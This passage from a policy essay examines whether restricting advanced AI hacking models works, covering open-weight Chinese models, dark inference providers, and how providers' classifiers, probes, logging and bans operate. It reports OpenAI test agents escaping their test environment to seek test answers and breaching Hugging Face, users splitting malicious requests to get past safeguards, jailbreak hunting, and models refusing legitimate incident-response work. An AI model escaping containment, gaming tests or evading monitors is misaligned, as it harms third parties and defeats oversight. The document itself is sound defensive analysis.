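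The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, does little to change this. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. These might help a company notice that a model is too dangerous to release, but none of them limits who may use the model or whether the company may publish its weights. The accord is voluntary, although its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law. The companies that signed were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with no Chinese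 developer among them.

### Chinese open-weight models

That absence matters because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A limit on weights that applied only to American companies would leave dark inference providers with nearly everything they have now.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. The director of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were under consideration. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) took these statements as a coordinated signal. Moonshot has said the model's gains came from changes to its design.

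Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Nvidia, other large technology companies and 179 startups objected. The startups' letter called the loss of such models "a tax on intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). The administration backed off for the time being.

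The US government has since turned to restricting access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to carry on, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, according to people familiar with the companies cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them attributed the delay partly to American labs getting better at blocking distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it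 loses all its overseas computing.

These estimates are anonymous, and in the meantime Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models several times its size. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect dark providers without anyone having to find them, because they can host only models that somebody has built.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions of its own, which would require licences to export the weights and core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the draft as covering any model that meets at least one of three thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public rankings. Analysts estimated that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and only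 four had reached the parameter threshold. GLM-5.2 falls short of both, so such a rule could have covered it only because of its ranking.

The ministry cited misuse by non-state attackers as a reason for the proposal. It also said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The rule could stop most major releases of weights or hardly any, depending on how officials use those exceptions. A separate part of the draft would ban exports of some AI tools for generating malicious code, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

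Chinese companies acted before the final version came out. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. If developers reduce these abilities by training an open-weight model to refuse, users can undo the change cheaply, but leaving the relevant material out of training should last longer. Alibaba's decision to withhold weights has a more obvious effect on dark inference providers. If Sophos is right that Luciferus, the chatbot advertised in August, runs on Qwen, its seller cannot upgrade to the new flagship and will have to use an older model or switch to another developer's.

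### Why a leaky restriction might be worth having

The simplest argument for restricting weights is that nobody can take them back once they are released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry more risk of misuse than closed ones, both for this reason and because they are so hard to guard and monitor. A government that wrongly blocks a model can reverse its decision a few weeks later, as the US did with Fable, but one that wrongly allows the release of weights cannot correct the error. This is a good reason to test models before release, even if most of them turn out to be harmless.

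Amodei asks for three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls are mainly meant to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, and Amodei expects them to help against criminals only indirectly. The testing is aimed at misuse. It would have to be global, with China's agreement, which Amodei thinks may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Amodei does not want a ban on open-weight models. American businesses are rarely the attackers, so stopping them from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse.

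Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones became scarcer. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the security concern is credible, but points out that a rich lab can comply with such rules more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's proposal partly answers this complaint by exempting less capable models.

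Amodei does not explain what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. MacCarthy would ban it. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since anyone else could download the file. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and notes that governments have banned guns anyway, with great benefit to public safety. In MacCarthy's view, attackers would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and American law reaches both. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive the models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as anything else sold on the dark web.

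The comparison with guns is weak in one respect, because every gun has to be made and transported, while a file can be copied for almost nothing. People can also share weights without Hugging Face and run them outside the United States, and MacCarthy concedes that offshore hosts and customers are the real enforcement problem. The hardware that runs the models is a better parallel to guns. A model the size of GLM-5.2 needs expensive machines, and a ban on hosting it would remove the cheapest and most convenient places to run it. MacCarthy's conclusion also doesn't fully address the problem. A ban is meant to stop attackers, so it has to make the models less useful to them and not just to ordinary companies and users.

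There is some evidence that it would. Buyers in the existing underground market get poor service, such as Xanthorox's broken web access or a cheaper model than the one they paid for, and they can't complain to anyone. The claim that underground access costs more has weaker support, because resellers of stolen or pooled accounts charge less than the labs. Higher prices are likely only for hidden hosting of large models, where the operator has to pay for the hardware.

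The known services are small, but their size does not show how a ban would affect the market, because open-weight models are still legal to download and host almost everywhere. Attackers may be ignoring these services because they can easily get what they need elsewhere.

Restriction may also be worthwhile because most attackers are not very skilled. Mishcon de Reya thinks that restricting weights hinders the lower tiers of attacker but does very little against those who can train or steal a model. Supporters can accept this and still favor restriction, because less skilled attackers are numerous and have the most to gain from a model that does the hard parts for them. One example is the hacktivist with stolen API keys in Anthropic's September threat report.

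Yet the number of attackers is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Uren describes Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. A handful of people seem to have driven much of the group's activity, and one of their main skills was persuading IT help desks to let them in. Restricting models could deter thousands of amateurs without affecting a group like this.

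Biological weapons are a different case, because a single success could be catastrophic. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. MacCarthy cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who used a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Yoon told the model that the aim was a global pandemic, asked how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. The anecdote shows that the model would not refuse, but not whether its answer would have helped.

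The value of a partial restriction depends on how likely each attacker is to succeed. Suppose that n people with access to a model want to cause a pandemic, and each independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To take invented figures, if p is one in 10,000, cutting n from 1,000 to 100 lowers that chance from about 9.5 percent to about 1 percent. If the model is so helpful that p is one in 100, the same cut lowers it only from near certainty to about 63 percent. Driving a model underground is therefore valuable while the task remains very hard even with the model's help. Once a model makes the task fairly easy, even a small hidden market is too large, and the only adequate restriction is to keep the ability out of published weights altogether.

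### What dark providers would have to be like

The safest assumption behind the case for restriction is that dark inference providers depend on other people's models. Investigators have not found one that trained a leading model from scratch. If labs stop publishing strong weights, these providers stop improving. But they keep the models that are already out, so no restriction can now push them below the level of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

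The restricted models must also be enough better than the published ones to matter to attackers, and stay ahead long enough for defenders to use the time. If open-weight models catch up within months, withholding a closed model gives defenders only those months. The vetted organisations also have to protect their accounts. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, and one leaked key could put Mythos on the resale market until Anthropic noticed.

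The restriction also depends on hidden hosting being hard to expand. The argument about unskilled attackers rests on their being unable to run a large model themselves, but a dark provider can run one for them. One competent operator with enough hardware could serve thousands of customers who lack both the skill and the hardware. The restriction therefore works only if such operators are few, expensive, unreliable or easy to shut down.

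Finally, restrictions must not push lawful customers to the hidden providers that attackers use. OpenAI's strategist Dean Ball, quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, warned that if regulation scared the big cloud companies away from serving Chinese models, it would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". With closed models, the labs' regional blocks have already helped create the shadow APIs that many academics now use. Lawful customers give a hidden provider steady income and make attackers harder to pick out, so a restriction that pushed enough of them to such providers could make the market bigger and more reliable than before.

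## The case that restriction fails and disarms defenders

Opponents of restriction agree that AI models have become good at hacking. They expect attackers to get that ability anyway, from open-weight models that nobody monitors. They think withholding the best hosted models mainly hurts the people who protect hospitals, banks and software projects.

### Saxe's argument

Joshua Saxe, who forecast a "dark economy" of inference in late June, published a policy argument to go with it on 1 July, the day Fable came back. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a long list of short points. The core of the argument has five premises:

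1. Defenders can gain more than attackers from a new hacking ability. There are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they control the software, so they can check it with AI before they release it.
2. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones.
3. Attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and training it further for attacks. They can then run it out of any lab's sight.
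4. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams at the labs watch for them and block them.
5. Nobody can stop these abilities from spreading, since that would take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

Saxe concludes that labs should make their best hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Saxe argues that blocking those abilities deprives defenders of a tool that attackers would not have used much. Saxe accepts logs and bans but objects to blocking an ability for everyone just because some customers would misuse it.

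Two of the premises depend on dark inference providers. A well-funded group can buy or rent the hardware to run a model the size of GLM-5.2 without a provider, but an attacker with little money or skill can run one unseen only if somebody else hosts it. The claim that attackers avoid monitored services also assumes they have an alternative. If hidden hosting is rare or poor, the argument still holds for capable groups. Everyone else would have to choose between a monitored model, a small model at home and no model, so restricting the monitored one would set them back.

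Saxe gives two reasons to think that defenders gain more. The first is that skilled teams can already break into any organisation they like, as penetration tests (authorised practice attacks) show, so AI adds less to what they can do. The second is that AI that helps attackers trick people has been widely available for years without transforming their operations. The first reason leaves out the amateurs whom restriction is mostly meant to stop, and the second rests on experience with weaker models. Saxe's view of the danger also seems unsettled, since Saxe called GLM-5.2 "the real security emergency" in a post only days before insisting in this one that the sky is not falling.

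Other security specialists also think the restricted models were less special than the restrictions implied. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter against the June order on Mythos and Fable. The letter described models of that class as good, but not uniquely good, at finding and weaponising software flaws. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos still thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and said it did really well at writing working exploits. That leaves something for a restriction to protect, because attackers use working exploits to turn known flaws into break-ins.

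Saxe also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models. This would give every hidden host better models, and Saxe accepts that it would give attackers more ability "in the shadows". But Saxe worries that most AI use in democracies could come to depend on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and that these models would be running commands on important servers. Saxe says this danger dramatically outweighs the help to attackers, but doesn't estimate the size of either.

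### Is control futile?

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that limits on who may use a model, export controls on models and chips, blocked queries, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research are all futile. He says most apply in only one country, most don't affect models people run themselves, and none accounts for how fast AI is developing around the world.

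Schneier's technical evidence concerns the harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and coordinates its work. The Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. If a good harness can make up for a weaker model, withholding the best model achieves less than it seems to. But Aisle is a specialist company, and it knew from the published results that there was something to find. Attackers without its skill would need someone to supply the harness, and Saxe expects the dark economy to include businesses that do this.

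Schneier rejects three remedies in an earlier essay, *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. He argues that guardrails fail because people will pass around models that have none. Having models report malicious requests to the authorities fails for the same reason, and could gain "a few months at best". Removing the dangerous knowledge fails because it is the same knowledge that defenders need, just as a doctor who can treat poisoning also knows how to poison.

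A measure that causes only a few months' delay isn't futile if somebody uses the time. National measures can also have effects abroad. The US rule on overseas computing reportedly helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Schneier's own account of the danger also gives some support to restriction. He argues that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also gives them a code of ethics, whereas AI provides the ability without the training. If so, the people most worth slowing down are those who lack the skills to do harm without a capable model, and they are also the easiest to slow down.

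Uren makes the narrower and more defensible claim that policy should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. Uren therefore wants governments to put less effort into strong guardrails and export bans and more into improving the security of their own systems and private ones. Uren doesn't think this world has arrived, and says that attackers can't yet simply ask an open-weight model to carry out a fully automated campaign. However, experts who use such models already work faster.

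In Uren's future, dark inference providers would have little to sell, because nobody would need to rent the hardware. They matter in the years before that, while the strongest open-weight models still need expensive machines. Uren's forecast is partly about how quickly strong models will shrink or hardware will get cheaper. If that takes long, governments could usefully act against the hosts in the meantime.

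The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) is more moderate still. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but warns that working on access takes effort away from defences. While the White House was tightening control over models, it was also proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the American cyber-defence agency. The cut is hard to justify under any theory of cyber risk, but it was a separate decision, and a government could restrict models and fund defence at the same time. The essay's other objection, which doesn't depend on budgets, is that restriction leaves a few companies and officials to decide who gets to use the most powerful AI.

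### The open-weights letter

In July, while American officials were considering action against Chinese models, much of the technology industry opposed limits on open weights. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, was first published with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. The launch of Kimi K3 set off the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and named OpenAI as a later one. An August copy of the letter lists about 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

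Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology. On security, the signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also argue that open models let many teams look for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

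The letter opposes limits on publishing weights, while Saxe's main conclusion is about access to hosted models, so one can accept either without the other. The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Security companies such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Zscaler also signed. They know defenders' needs firsthand, though they too gain from more models to build on.

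In a statement that Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei agreed with much of it but denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Amodei supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic left readers to work out what follows. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines is also unsure that openness favours defenders, although it wants to find a safe way to publish powerful models. A model that helps defenders find and fix flaws could also help attackers exploit many systems that haven't been patched yet.

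Anthropic had made an argument like the letter's a month earlier. The Next Web noted that the company objected to the June order partly because the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This objection is sound when the other models are as good, but not while only one lab's model has the ability.

### The Hugging Face incident

Opponents of restriction most often cite a case from the same month. Between 11 and 13 July, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intruder obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

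Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from daily noise, detected the intrusion. To learn what the intruder had touched, the security team had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events produced by a swarm of automated agents. Reading it by hand would have taken days, so the team turned to AI.

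Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to control its programs. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys within hours. None of the attack data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

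Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused. Its later technical timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Schneier's essay says that OpenAI's models refused too. A commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, also overstates what happened by crediting the Chinese model with defusing the danger. The model was used to work out what had happened, while people closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

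David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, soon argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". He said that attackers already used AI agents and respected no guardrails, so defenders needed the same abilities.

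At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew who the attacker was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the test answers. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never meant to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took no payment for its investigation, also traced the attack to OpenAI's test agents.

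Neither a criminal nor a dark inference provider took part in the attack. The attacker had no safeguards because a lab had turned them off for a test, and nobody outside OpenAI could buy access to its main model, use it through a stolen account or download it. Schneier may be right that many models could have done the same with a good harness, but an attack by OpenAI's unreleased prototype is not evidence for that.

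The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders during an attack. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

Providers could also have let the team through without dropping the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic already ran a free programme that let security professionals apply for fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, though not on Fable. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention whether it had applied. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own programme for trusted defenders, and a later version of Anthropic's programme has a tier that expressly covers incident response and malware analysis. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* likewise traces the refusals to the provider's inability to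 check who was asking and why. OpenMined develops technology for such checks, so it has a stake in this explanation, but Hugging Face's own description of the refusals supports it.

The refusals did not leave Hugging Face disarmed either, because GLM-5.2 was available and worked. That makes the episode a stronger argument against banning open weights than against restricting hosted models. The use of a Chinese model is also awkward for Saxe, whose case for American open models rests on the danger of letting Chinese ones into important systems. Few organisations could have done the same, because Hugging Face has its own hardware and some of the world's leading experts on open models. A hospital in the same position would probably have had to send its logs, including the passwords in them, to an outside provider.

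### Does restriction do nothing to attackers?

Restriction can still have an effect even if some attackers can get a capable model. It would have none only if every attacker who matters had a substitute as good, as cheap and as safe to use as the restricted model. An open-weight model that is months behind isn't as good, and attackers who can't run one themselves have to trust an underground seller. These obstacles may be small for a state or a large ransomware group, but they are larger for someone like the young man in Ethiopia who, in Uren's account, hacked the 14 companies with vague prompts and left his own CV on the server he was using.

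That case also counts against the premise that attackers avoid monitored services, because the attacker used monitored models throughout. Saxe could reply that this attacker was careless and that serious criminals would avoid such models.

A better reply is that restriction affects defenders as well as attackers. Brian Williamson, the consultant who wrote the CEPA commentary, says that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. A delay is useful only if defenders have the withheld model while it lasts. The June order gave them no such advantage, since it cut off everybody. Glasswing gives access to about 200 organisations, while the many thousands of companies outside it must wait for their suppliers' fixes or make do with a filtered model. If attackers get the same ability from an open-weight model before those companies are ready, the restriction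 has left the companies with less time to prepare.

This objection is strongest against broad blocks. It is much weaker against a scheme that gives access to any defender who can prove who they are, provided the checks are quick and small organisations can pass them.

### Would defenders use wider access?

Wide access helps only the defenders who act on it. According to the Stimson Center's essay, Mythos finds vulnerabilities but doesn't patch them, and the people who do often can't keep up with the reports they already get. Saxe's own list of what lets attackers in consists largely of old problems: login pages exposed to the internet, accounts protected only by a password, and unpatched software with known flaws. Schneier notes that the latest official advice on these problems repeats what experts told the US Senate in 1998. Organisations that have ignored cheap, simple fixes for decades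 may be slow to adopt an expensive new one.

Saxe replies that defenders are already losing and so have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe said that defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still relied mostly on tricking people and exploiting known bugs. Saxe therefore thought that releasing Mythos and GPT-5.6 sooner would have done more good than harm.

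The evidence is encouraging but doesn't quite support that conclusion. Some defenders had Mythos through Glasswing when attackers did not, so the fixes could equally be a success for restricted access. And if attackers mostly use known bugs against owners who haven't installed existing fixes, finding thousands of new bugs doesn't help those owners. Saxe acknowledges how little anyone has measured. Saxe told ChinaTalk that no part of the US government tracks all the signs of how adversaries use AI, and is trying to set up an organisation that would track both attackers and defenders.

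*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review logs on that scale. Existing open models can already do much of this work, so limits on future, more dangerous weights would not take that ability away from defenders. Stout opposes such limits, but would make companies that run APIs responsible for stopping abuse there, because they see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before any regulator does.

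## Controls that a provider can apply to its own service

Stout proposes making API companies responsible for stopping abuse. This is a third position, which leaves the dangerous ability in the model and controls what customers do with it. Under this approach, a hospital's security team can ask the strongest model to look for flaws in the hospital's own systems, but the provider has to notice when a customer asks it to look for flaws in somebody else's.

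These controls do not affect hidden hosting, because its operators have no reason to install filters or keep records for investigators. API-level controls can replace restriction only in the narrower sense that they let defenders keep using the best models while making those models harder and riskier to misuse. Like restriction, they help only while the best hosted models are better than those attackers can run themselves.

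### One model, two sets of controls

A provider can change a lot about its service without altering the model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have "the same underlying model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable has extra safeguards that cover biology as well as hacking.

The safeguards make a large difference to what a customer gets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable's classifiers detect a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the service tells the user. In one test, Anthropic gave its models a set of known crashes in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to build a working exploit. Mythos 5 with safeguards off succeeded in 88.4 percent of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent.

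The block has two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which uses the conversation and the probe's result to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. Anthropic gave the most weight to long tasks that an AI model carries out by itself, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

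Anthropic also tried the safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but it took them an average of 27 turns (a turn is one step of the model's work), so the model had usually done a fair amount of work by then.

Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. The technique that Amazon's researchers found within days of the release was much narrower, but it still led to the June shutdown.

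Both stages sit outside the weights. A thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

Checking requests one at a time catches the crude cases. Lee points out in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) that a prompt that triggers a filter could be a researcher's curiosity, a typo or the first probe of an attack. A provider can learn more from a whole session, because refusals accumulate and a program sends requests at more regular intervals than a person does.

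Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a case that shows why providers need this wider view. A user was building malware to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions.

Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. They matter more now that models can carry out attacks by themselves, because such attacks take a great many requests. Lee cites a state-sponsored espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. But ordinary coding agents also make many requests, and an attacker can spread requests across many accounts, so a limit low enough to stop a campaign would also block a lot of legitimate work.

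A provider that retains logs can search them later for what its filters missed. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. It promises not to train on this data and to record every time an employee views it. Some business customers had previously paid for services that kept no data, but they don't have that option with these models.

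The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives a less obvious reason for the policy. Attackers sometimes take over a customer's account and use the model to attack that customer's own systems or staff. Anthropic has caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

People then have to decide what a pattern means. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It used what it learned to update its classifiers and probes. When investigators confirm a case, they try to ban every account they can link to the same person.

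Companies also share indicators, such as the internet addresses and domain names an attacker used, so that others can look for the same customer. One company may see only part of an operation. The September threat report describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played about 4,700 invented people on these apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Other companies' models suggested replies for the studio's human workers and made the profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had got past their reviews.

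All these controls can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could later run another classifier over them, and it found no worrying misuse. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

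### Why rare attackers are hard to pick out

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. To use invented numbers, suppose a provider has a million accounts, 10 of them run by attackers, and its detector catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 legitimate accounts.

The detector finds 9 of the 10 attackers, but it also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,990 accounts, or about 1,000 innocent customers. Attackers therefore hold about 0.9 percent of the flagged accounts (9 ÷ 1,009), and a provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 111 innocent customers for each attacker. Catching the tenth attacker would barely change this ratio, so the provider needs fewer false alarms or more evidence.

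The provider could then check the flagged accounts for evidence about the customer, such as whether the account belongs to a real company with a reason to do this work. If 90 percent of attackers fail this check but only 1 percent of innocent customers do, the list of accounts that fail will be short enough for people to read.

| Stage (invented figures) | Attackers | Innocent customers | Attackers' share |
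|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Also fail the customer check | About 8 | About 10 | About 45% |

The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that innocent customers who trip the detector are no more likely than other innocent customers to fail the second check. That is doubtful for freelance security testers, who routinely ask for exploits and may not have a company. The second check could also miss an attacker using a stolen account, because the account's real owner would pass it.

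A provider can also accept more false alarms when the consequence for the customer is mild. By Anthropic's early figures, Fable's classifiers triggered in just under 5 percent of sessions at launch, which would be far too high if each trigger led to a ban. Instead, those customers got an answer from a weaker model, which is annoying for someone in the middle of defensive work but lets them keep their account.

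Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries the company does not serve. About 52,000 people appealed, and 1,700 of them won, or roughly 3 percent. That percentage doesn't measure how many bans were wrongful, because plenty of innocent customers would go to a competitor instead of appealing. Compared with the total, the 832 hacking accounts look like the rare cases in the illustration, although the two figures cover different periods and the 832 may not include every ban for hacking.

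Outsiders cannot measure how well providers' detectors work, because no provider publishes traffic labelled as honest or malicious. Lee therefore simulated the customers of an imaginary lab and trained a standard detector on them. Lee scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 when a detector finds nearly all the attackers with few false alarms. The detector scored 0.993 when measured against the truth, which Lee knew because the data were simulated, but 0.313 when measured against the labels a real safety team would have, which arrive late and contain mistakes.

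So a provider could mistake an excellent detector for a poor one. The simulation is weak evidence that real detectors score as high as 0.993, because Lee wrote the rules that the simulated attackers followed. Malicious sessions also made up about 2 percent of the simulated total, a far larger share than in the illustration above.

### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's September threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its operators had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, also used Claude. One of them went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about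 three hours.

Anthropic also found a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software stole customers' logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic selected these cases itself, and it can't report misuse it didn't notice. It also often discovered the misuse late. By then, the ShinyHunters affiliates had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, mixing the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards, probably for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the finished system, which runs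 on local models.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos; all the hacking cases involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is the most useful evidence that controls make the best models harder to misuse, but it is not strong, because Fable had been on general sale for only about two of the months covered, and Anthropic built both the safeguards and the detection. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. In April, however, a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

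The biological cases show most clearly how the controls work together. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help with vaccines, but the application named a military research institute, and Anthropic's investigators investigated further.

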